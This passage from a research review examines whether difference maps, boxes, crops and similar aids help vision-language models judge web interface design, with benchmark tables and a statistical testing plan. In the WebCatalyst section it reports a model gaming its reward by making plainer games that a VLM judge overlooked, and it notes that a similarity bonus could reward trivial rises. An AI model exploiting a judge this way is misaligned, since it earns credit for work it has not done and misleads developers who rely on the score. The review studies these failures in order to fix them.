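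The researchers trained 11 specialised captioning models on part of this data. These models describe the change between two images and were originally built for photographs or satellite images. The table compares four of them with two pixel-comparison methods and two general VLMs from 2024.

| Method | Non-meaningful changes ignored | Meaningful changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 0% | 100% |
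| Pixel comparison with tolerance | 7% | 98% |
| SEN (trained) | 96% | 96% |
| ICT-Net (trained) | 97% | 94% |
| RSICCformer (trained) | 86% | 95% |
| RMNet (trained) | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | almost 100% | 66% |

The tolerance combines a 10% threshold with an allowance for softened edges. It barely helped, which suggests that no single threshold separates the two groups. The trained models separated them well, although the second column counts only whether a model reported some change. Their descriptions were often poor. The best of the 11 models scored 0.33 out of 1 on SPICE, which measures whether a caption names the right objects, properties and relations.

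The result is weaker evidence against pixel comparison than it seems, because every non-meaningful pair contains a real edit to the page. Some pixels therefore always differ, and a method that reports any difference can only score 0%. The test also provides little information about noise from different machines or fonts, since the same browser rendered both versions under the same conditions.

The trained models may be poorly suited to judging design detail, because the changes they learned to ignore include small shifts, subtle misalignment and slight changes of colour. The low button on the pricing page would probably fall into one of these categories, and a model that ignores 97% of such changes would most likely describe the page as unchanged. Zhang and colleagues chose the categories for regression testing, where reporting such changes wastes a reviewer's time. A design judge needs different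 criteria for which changes are harmless.

Some of the changes may also have been too small for the models to detect. The researchers shrank every screenshot to 512 × 512 pixels, which reduces an 8-pixel shift on a 1280 × 720 page to about 3 pixels horizontally or 6 vertically. They found that captions generally improved at higher resolution, but didn't report whether the models also missed fewer small changes.

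### What models notice without a map

VLMs need a difference map only if they can't reliably compare two screenshots without one. *DiffSpot* measures how well they do this, using 4,400 pairs of web page screenshots, each 1280 × 800 pixels. In 3,900 pairs, a program changed one CSS property of one element, such as its colour or font size. In the other 500, the screenshots are identical. The model sees both images and lists every difference it can find, without a map or any other aid.

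CSS changes often have side effects, so Zhang and colleagues checked each pair in three ways. The program had to find the changed element on the rendered page. At least one pixel inside the element's DOM box had to differ, because another style rule can cancel a change. Every pixel outside the box had to stay the same, which rules out changes that move other elements. The 8-pixel gap in the article would fail the third check.

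Each of 13 properties has 100 large, 100 medium and 100 small changes. For letter spacing, these are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.06 of the font size. In 16-pixel type, the smallest adds or removes about 1 pixel per letter. The table shows the share of changes that some of the 13 models found, and how often they reported a difference between identical screenshots.

| Model | Large | Medium | Small | All changes | False reports on identical pairs |
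|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0% |

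Even the best model missed about three changes in five, and no model found more than 23% of the small ones. Stronger models have since replaced these, so current scores are probably higher. A language model graded the answers, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed with it on 97% of a sample, so grading errors explain little of the poor result.

The low rates of false reports are encouraging. Claude Opus 4.7 reported a difference in only 2 of the 500 identical pairs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 flagged more than 60% of the clean pages when it judged single screenshots in *ScreenProof*. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and two identical images are the easiest possible case, but a reference does show the judge what the page should look like, which a single screenshot can't. A low rate can also occur because a model reports very little, as with InternVL3.5, which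 made no false reports but reported almost nothing at all.

### Size of the change and chance of detection

The results depended heavily on which property had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87% of the changes to how items are spread along a row, which move whole groups of text. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70% of the altered words and characters, which a model can detect by reading. No model found more than 27% of the changes to the direction of a colour gradient. The median model found 13% of the changes in corner radius and only 4% of those in line height. The type of website made much less difference, with average recall between 18% and 25% for all 15 types.

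Zhang and colleagues then found almost no correlation (−0.08) between each property's average recall and the average number of pixels that changed. Altered text and shifted elements changed few pixels but were relatively easy to find, while changes to gradients and line heights affected many pixels and were among the hardest to find. Recall also had almost no correlation (+0.06) with the distance between the two images as measured by CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their content.

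These correlations rest on only 13 points, one for each property, so the −0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Size clearly matters within a single property, because recall fell steadily from large changes to small ones. The results support the narrower claim that a change in one property can be much harder to notice than a smaller change in another.

A map that shows only the size of each difference doesn't show how serious the difference is or what caused it. If a page has a reversed gradient in its banner and one wrong digit in a price, the map has a large bright area over the banner and a few bright pixels at the price. A judge that follows the brightness or area of the marks would start with the banner, although the wrong price is probably the more serious fault. The map also looks much the same whether the gradient changed direction, the banner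 changed colour or an image failed to load.

A map is therefore more useful as a list of places to look than as a measure of how bad the page is. The program can mark every region with equal strength, then give the judge a matching crop from each image and, where possible, the changed property and its two values. On *DiffSpot*'s pairs, even a plain pixel map would mark the right element every time, since nothing outside that element changes. *DiffSpot* tested the models only without a map, so it is unknown whether a judge given one would name the change correctly.

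### Maps as input to a model

Kim and colleagues gave models difference maps, though not for interfaces. Their benchmark, *VLM-SubtleBench*, has 13,000 multiple-choice questions about pairs of similar images, such as which object has disappeared or which image is sharper. The images include photographs, video frames, game scenes, X-rays, aerial views and simple drawn shapes. People answered 95.5% of a sample correctly.

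The researchers tried several ways of presenting each pair to GPT-5-main. They drew a grid over both images, joined them side by side into one picture, or added a third image that blended the two equally. In the subtraction condition, the third image was the stretched greyscale map described above. In the highlighting condition, the model received copies of both images with green boxes around the largest differences and everything else dimmed. The table shows accuracy overall and for three of the ten kinds of question.

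| Presentation | All questions | Position of objects | Missing or added objects | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate images | 71.3% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| With a grid | 70.6% | 51.0% | 75.8% | 82.6% |
| Joined side by side | 68.2% | 44.6% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| With a blended image | 70.2% | 53.6% | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| With a difference map | 71.2% | 55.4% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| With boxes on differences | 71.5% | 54.9% | 86.5% | 77.8% |

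None of these aids gained more than 0.2 points. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering gained 1.8 points without any change to the images. Joining the images was the worst option, so a judge should probably receive the page and its reference as separate images.

The averages combine large gains and large losses. Boxes raised accuracy on missing or added objects by 11 points, and the map raised accuracy on positions by 5. In many of those pairs, only an object changes. The same aids lowered accuracy on image quality by 4 to 7 points. The image-quality pairs are video frames in which nearly every pixel may differ. Kim and colleagues found that the boxes often missed the relevant area when brightness or quality varied across the image.

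Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed a similar pattern with the greyscale map. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.1% on positions and fell from 78.4% to 63.0% on image quality. (The researchers didn't report results with boxes for this model.)

If nothing shifts, a page rendered under fixed conditions resembles the pairs where the aids helped. A page with the 8-pixel gap is more like the video frames, because the map marks nearly everything below the heading. This gives some reason to expect a map to help an interface judge if the program aligns the elements first. But the benchmark contains no interfaces, and its questions specify what kind of difference to look for. Every pair also contains a difference to find, so the benchmark can't show whether a map would lead a judge to report harmless differences.

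### References in systems that generate pages

Several recent systems that train models to write web pages use a reference to give feedback or to compute part of the score. In *Learning Only with Images* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a model rebuilds a page from a screenshot in up to four attempts. After each attempt, a larger VLM compares the rendered page with the original and describes the differences in words, such as a wrong colour or a missing element. At the end, a similarity score from the same VLM becomes part of the reward.

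The method needs no examples of correct code. On 500 test pages, it raised the average score GPT-4o gave a 7-billion-parameter model from 84.2 to 91.5 out of 100. Part of that gain may have little to do with the visual comparison, because the reward weighted similarity at only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for correct formatting and 1.0 for using the feedback tool. The researchers limit the method to reconstruction, where the original image defines the right answer.

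*VisRefiner* trains a model to make the comparison itself. The model receives the rendered page, the target screenshot and the current code, and writes improved code. For the first stage of training, Deng and colleagues created about 20,000 examples. Some use a correct page that a program damaged by changing its colours, layout, alignment, components, images or text, and others use a page with an earlier model's mistakes. Each example shows both screenshots and the code that repairs the page, so the model can learn which code change removes which visible difference.

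In the second stage, the model earns a reward for bringing the page closer to the target. The measure is the CLIP similarity s between the two images, and the relative improvement is

- (s after − s before) / (1 − s before)

If the similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the model has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so the improvement is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The model receives this value plus 1 point for any rise, and loses 1 point if the code is invalid.

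On the researchers' own 100 test pages, the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 87.5 across five similarity scores, and the trained model averaged 92.0. The model scored 90.8 after the first stage alone, so most of the gain came from the paired examples. Letting the trained model revise its first attempt once added another 0.5. Training had therefore mainly improved the model's first attempts and only slightly improved its ability to correct its own mistakes.

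CLIP is a weak measure of small faults. In *DiffSpot*, its distances stayed within a narrow range for all 13 properties, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is insensitive to many CSS changes. Correcting the low button on the pricing page might hardly change the similarity score. The bonus for any rise in that score makes this worse, because a tiny rise for an unrelated reason earns the same point as a real repair.

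In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a reference quite differently. Their system, WebCatalyst, trains a model to write small browser games. An AI agent plays each game, and a VLM scores it from 0 to 100. The researchers noticed that the model learned to raise this score by making games that worked better but looked plainer, because the VLM overlooked the decline in appearance.

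A second judge therefore compares a screenshot of the game with one of a reference game that GPT-5.5 wrote for the same request. To avoid start-up and error screens, the program picks the highest-scoring screenshot of each game. The second judge compares layout, visual hierarchy and completeness, and gives a penalty of up to 100 if the new game looks clearly worse, or 0 if it looks as good or better. The reward is the first judge's score minus the penalty, divided by 100, so a game with a score of 80 and a penalty of 15 gets a reward of 0.65.

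| Training | Appearance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| First judge only | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With the model's own earlier games as references | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's games as references | 82.3 | 58.2 |

The penalty more than reversed the decline in appearance but lost part of the gain in function. The two kinds of reference did about equally well, but several measures declined later in training when the references were the model's own games. Results were more stable with GPT-5.5's games. These scores come from an automated benchmark, so they don't show whether people would also have preferred the games. They suggest that a judge can miss a decline in appearance when shown a page alone but detect it when also shown a good example.

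None of these three systems gives a judge a difference map. They all rely on a model to compare two images, which *DiffSpot* found models do poorly. *VLM-SubtleBench* seems to be the only recent test of a difference map as input to a VLM, and apparently no one has published an experiment that gives one to an interface judge.

### Tasks without a single correct page

A difference map is useful only if the page is supposed to match the reference, as when a model rebuilds a page from a screenshot or a developer checks that an update hasn't changed the rest of an app. It isn't useful for a request like "a pricing page with three plans", because two good designers could arrange the plans in columns or rows, choose different colours and write different text. Subtracting one design from the other would mark most of the screen, and pairing up their elements wouldn't help much because few would have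 a counterpart.

WebCatalyst avoids this problem by having the judge decide only whether the new page looks worse than the reference, not whether they look the same. But that is a matter of taste, so the result depends on the judge and on the model that made the reference. A sparse but well-made page might lose points when compared with a busier reference.

For some faults, one part of a page can serve as the reference for another. A program could lay the Basic card over the Business card and subtract one from the other. The result would show differences in the text, which are intended, and in the corners, which should match. This would only work for elements that repeat, and the program would still need to be told that the designer meant them to match. Most open-ended tasks have no correct version to compare against for the choice of colours, the order of the content or the balance of the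 whole page.

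## How much closer the aids bring judges to human raters

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an interface judge agrees with people more when it has one of these aids than when it judges the same pages without it. Several studies measure how far judges' verdicts are from human raters' without the aids, which gives an idea of how much room there is for improvement.

### Where judges stand without the aids

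Li and colleagues built *WebDevJudge* from a public dataset of 10,501 requests, each with two web pages that AI models wrote for it. They filtered and sampled these down to 654 pairs. Two annotators with a software engineering background compared the pages using a rubric tree, a set of yes-or-no tests of a page's purpose, appearance and behaviour whose results add up to an overall verdict. The annotators picked a winner in 545 pairs and declared a tie in 109.

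GPT-4.1, the best judge, agreed with these labels on about 70% of pairs, compared with about 85% for people. Ties may explain part of this gap. A judge that never declared a tie could agree on at most 545 of the 654 pairs (83.3%), even if it picked every winner correctly.

Many of the errors that Li and colleagues analysed concern function, and boxes, rulers and crops would do little to prevent them. One request asked for a star rating labelled "Demonstration", and the page had one labelled "Presentation". People accepted it as equivalent, but the models didn't. The researchers also wrote 502 test cases about whether a page can carry out a given task. When GPT-4.1 read the code, it recognised 90% of the tasks that worked, but 28% of the tasks it approved didn't work. An AI agent that tried the tasks on the page was wrong about 18% of those it approved, but it recognised 70% of the working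 ones, because it sometimes failed to operate a page that worked.

Agreement was much higher in *ArtifactsBench*. Several front-end engineers, who didn't know the judge's scores, scored the pages that six models had made for 280 requests. The median of their scores was the human verdict. Each request had six pages, which make 15 pairs. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro put a pair in the same order as the engineers with each set of inputs.

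| Input | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Code and three screenshots | 91.0% |
| Code and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Code and a written description of the screenshots | 81.7% |
| Code only | 79.1% |
| Screenshots only | 74.9% |
| Written description only | 70.6% |

Adding three screenshots to the code raised the result by 11.9 points over code alone. In *WebDevJudge*, one screenshot added only 0.8 points for GPT-4.1. Because the three screenshots follow an interaction, part of their benefit probably comes from showing what the page does rather than from giving a better view of its details. The 11.9-point gain is still the clearest evidence that extra images can bring a judge closer to human raters.

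The 91% and 70% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different pages, labels and scoring methods. The choice of judge also matters, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 71.3% in *ArtifactsBench* with the same code and three screenshots.

Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM as a UI Judge*, asked about layout more directly. Online workers rated 30 interfaces, such as landing pages and digital receipts, from 1 to 7 on nine statements. The researchers dropped rushed or incomplete responses and the six interfaces that professionals hadn't made, leaving 9,296 responses. For each pair of interfaces, the one with the higher average rating counted as people's choice. The table shows how often each of two models from 2024 made the same choice as people.

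| Statement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The interface is interesting | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| It is aesthetically pleasing | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| It has a clear visual hierarchy | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| The layout is uncluttered | 55.0% | 54.6% |
| It looks easy to use | 47.0% | 51.0% |
| Average of all nine | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The models barely beat the 50% expected by chance on clutter, but people hardly distinguished between these layouts either. Their average rating for clutter was 6.1 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With about 390 responses per interface, each average is uncertain by about 0.12 points either way, so the order of many pairs may be due to chance. The models' agreement with people was only slightly above 50% when people's averages were close, but rose to about 90% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude when the averages were furthest apart.

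Training can bring a judge's choices closer to people's without any marks on the screenshot. To build PerceptUI, Bougie and colleagues had GPT-5.5 explain why a person had chosen one answer over the others, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these explanations. They then refined the model's prompt automatically. PerceptUI agreed with designers on which of two app screens was better 79.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5, 53.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.1% for UIClip, an earlier model trained on interface pairs.

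*Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, 2026) used a different standard, 300 pairs of interfaces for which A/B tests on users had shown which version was more effective. GPT-5 picked the winner in both presentation orders for 31% of pairs, and PerceptUI did so for 44%. Random choice would give 25%. These results concern what users do, which may differ from what they find well designed. PerceptUI and its rivals all had low agreement on *WebDevJudge*, where they saw only screenshots.

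The newest result comes from *FigmaEval*, in which professional designers compared app designs without knowing which AI model had made them. Scores from three judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the designers' preferences in 76.6% of comparisons. The judges agreed with the designers more often on the ranking of the 11 models than on individual comparisons. Of the 55 pairs of models, they put 48 in the same order as the designers and 6 in the opposite order, while the designers had the remaining pair tied. All six reversals were among five models with win rates between 47% and 50%. The comparison uses the total over 22 criteria, so it doesn't show how well the judges rated layout by itself.

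### What tests of the aids measured

The table compares the main results for the five aids. "None found" marks an effect that no known experiment has isolated for that aid.

| Aid | Placement | Fault detection | Agreement with people's verdicts | Models | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Right page element named 0 to 4.8 points more often | None found | None found | Six models from 2024 | Boxes also prompted extra proposals |
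| Numbered labels | Right object found in photographs: 25.7% to 86.4% | None found | None found | GPT-4V | Another model had already drawn the regions |
| Rulers with close-ups | IoU from 0.12 to 0.36 and from 0.23 to 0.35 | None found | None found | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | The models also received worked examples |
| Section crops | None found | F1 from 0.46 to 0.78 | None found | GPT-5 | Structured page data replaced raw HTML |
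| Difference maps | None found | None found for interfaces; 71.3% to 71.2% on questions about other images | None found | GPT-5-main | Every pair contained a difference |

The figures come from Röder and colleagues for boxes, Yang and colleagues for labels, Duan and colleagues for rulers with close-ups, Wang and colleagues for section crops, and Kim and colleagues for difference maps. The slight rise in experts' ratings of Duan and colleagues' critiques comes closest to measuring agreement with human raters, but those experts rated written comments, not verdicts on pages.

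An aid may help a judge find more faults without bringing its verdicts closer to those of human raters. Suppose one page has six faults and another has four, but people prefer the first because its faults are minor. A judge that finds half the faults on each page counts three against two and prefers the second. With an aid that reveals every fault, the judge counts six against four and still prefers the second.

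Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the judge sees. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring 200 pairs of web pages in which people clearly preferred one page. In the first, a judge gave each page a single score for its code and appearance together. In the second, the judge gave each page four scores, two based on the screenshot and two on the code, and a program averaged them.

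| Outcome | One score | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference as people | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| Draw | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Opposite preference | 23.0% | 22.0% |

Agreement rose by 21 points, mostly because of fewer draws. Counting each draw as half right reduces the gain to 11 points. An aid could produce a similar gain without helping the judge see the page more clearly, if it led the judge to list more items and so give finer scores.

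### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

People disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose that one page in each pair is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p. If raters make their mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- agreement between two raters = p² + (1 − p)²

If each rater is right on 90% of pairs (p = 0.9), two raters agree with each other on 82%. A perfect judge would agree with either rater on 90%, so the agreement between two people isn't a strict upper limit for a judge. The majority of three such raters would be right on 97% of pairs, so a perfect judge would agree with that majority on 97%.

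Mistaken labels also hide part of an aid's benefit. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes,

- measured gain = real gain × (2p − 1)

Suppose an aid raises the share of pairs the judge gets right from 70% to 80%. If the labels are right 90% of the time, measured agreement rises from 66% to 74%, a gain of 8 points instead of 10. If they are right only 75% of the time, it rises from 60% to 65%. (Real raters may share the same habits, and some pairs have no better page, so these formulas are only a rough guide.)

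Experts can disagree widely about interfaces, as those who rated Duan and colleagues' critiques did. The two experts who re-labelled *WebDevJudge* pairs without a rubric agreed with the original voters on only 53% of pairs when ties were included, and 77% when ties were excluded.

A rubric reduces disagreement. In a test on 50 pairs, two annotators who used one agreed 92% of the time with ties included, compared with 65% in the test without a rubric. But part of that increase may come from asking a narrower question. If a rubric asks whether the buttons line up, two raters can easily agree that they don't, even if one would never have noticed and the other finds it ugly. If a judge is meant to reflect people's taste, a strict rubric removes some of the variation it should predict.

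### When an aid changes the human standard

People may also change their answers if they receive the same aid as the judge. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this outside interface design. It used figures from computer vision papers that show the outputs of competing methods side by side, such as 3D models or edited photographs. Each paper claims that one output is best on a particular criterion, and *VisionQ* treats that claim as the correct answer.

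Two raters chose the best output without seeing the names of the methods. For 79 questions, they then answered again on a second screen that added a reference image, such as the original photograph. One rater's agreement with the authors rose from 58.2% to 64.6% (5 more questions), and the other's from 43.0% to 55.7% (10 more).

The raters had already seen each set of outputs once, so seeing them again may explain part of the change. The correct answers are also debatable, because the authors almost always prefer their own method. Both raters made a choice on 88 questions, and they picked the same output on 70.5% of them.

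Across 205 questions, the reference image raised the judges' agreement with the authors by 4.9 to 9.8 points for five larger models, though one of those gains could be due to chance. It lowered agreement by 8.8 points for the smallest model.

An interface judge with a reference design could give a more accurate answer and still agree less with people who never saw the design. The raters it is compared with should see the design too if the judge checks whether a developer followed it, but only the page if the judge predicts how visitors will react.

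### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the judge, prompt and pages the same and change only the aid. The judge would see the plain screenshot, then the screenshot with each aid alone, and then with all the aids together. Removing one aid at a time from the full set would show whether any of them is redundant, without running all 32 combinations of five aids. Testing difference maps would also require a run with the reference design but no map, since the reference may account for the whole gain.

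Each aid would also need a sham version that changes the input in a similar way but leaves out the useful information, like the random crops Ge and colleagues used.

| Aid | Possible sham |
|---|---|
| Boxes | The same number and sizes of boxes in random places |
| Numbered labels | Dots of the same size in the same places |
| Rulers | Tick marks without numbers |
| Crops | Random regions of the same size |
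| Difference map | The map from another pair of pages |

A sham aid can mislead the judge. For example, a box that cuts across two buttons may look like a layout fault. A useful aid should therefore work better than both the sham and the plain screenshot.

The test should include clean pages, because judges raise so many false alarms. It should also include pairs that people consider equally good, and let both the raters and the judge declare a tie. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, most human raters found no clear difference in 30 of 60 pairs, but most of the VLM judges did so in only 5. An aid that makes small differences more visible could widen that gap.

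People and AI judges should rate layout and detail separately. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild documents as HTML, similarly has its human raters and AI judges assess page arrangement and text appearance separately. It includes 1,872 human comparisons.

When Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. A judge's layout score could therefore be just its general impression of the page, even when layout has its own question. Vu and colleagues suggest testing for this with items on which two criteria favour different answers. For example, one version of the pricing page could have the low button and the other the clipped label. A judge that follows the question should prefer the second version for layout and the first for detail.

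Several people should rate each pair of screenshots without the aid, and a separate group should rate the same pairs with it. This would show whether the aid changes the human ratings used as the standard, without anyone having to rate the same pair twice. The judge should see each pair in both orders and give its verdict in the same format every time.

### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

Suppose the judge makes 300 comparisons and agrees with people on 210 (70%) without an aid and 222 (74%) with one. The aid corrects 30 wrong verdicts and makes 18 right ones wrong.

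| | Agrees with people with the aid | Disagrees with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees without the aid** | 192 | 18 |
| **Disagrees without the aid** | 30 | 60 |

Only the 48 verdicts that changed can show whether the aid helps. If it made no real difference, about half of these changes would be corrections. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

- (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

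This 4-point gain is not significant at the 5% level, because the test statistic is below the required 3.84. If the aid had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

The two agreement rates alone aren't enough to calculate this statistic. If the aid had corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled none, the gain would also be 4 points, but the statistic would be 12.0, well above the threshold. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of corrected and spoiled verdicts as well as the overall agreement.

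With 400 comparisons and the same rates, the aid would correct 40 verdicts and spoil 24. The statistic would be 4.0, just enough for significance. But these counts would vary between samples, so if an aid really corrects 10% of verdicts and spoils 6%, the experiment needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Testing several aids raises the risk of a false success. If five useless aids are tested independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference at the 5% level. Testing each aid at the 1% level keeps that risk below 5%, but the statistic then has to exceed 6.63, and the experiment needs more comparisons.
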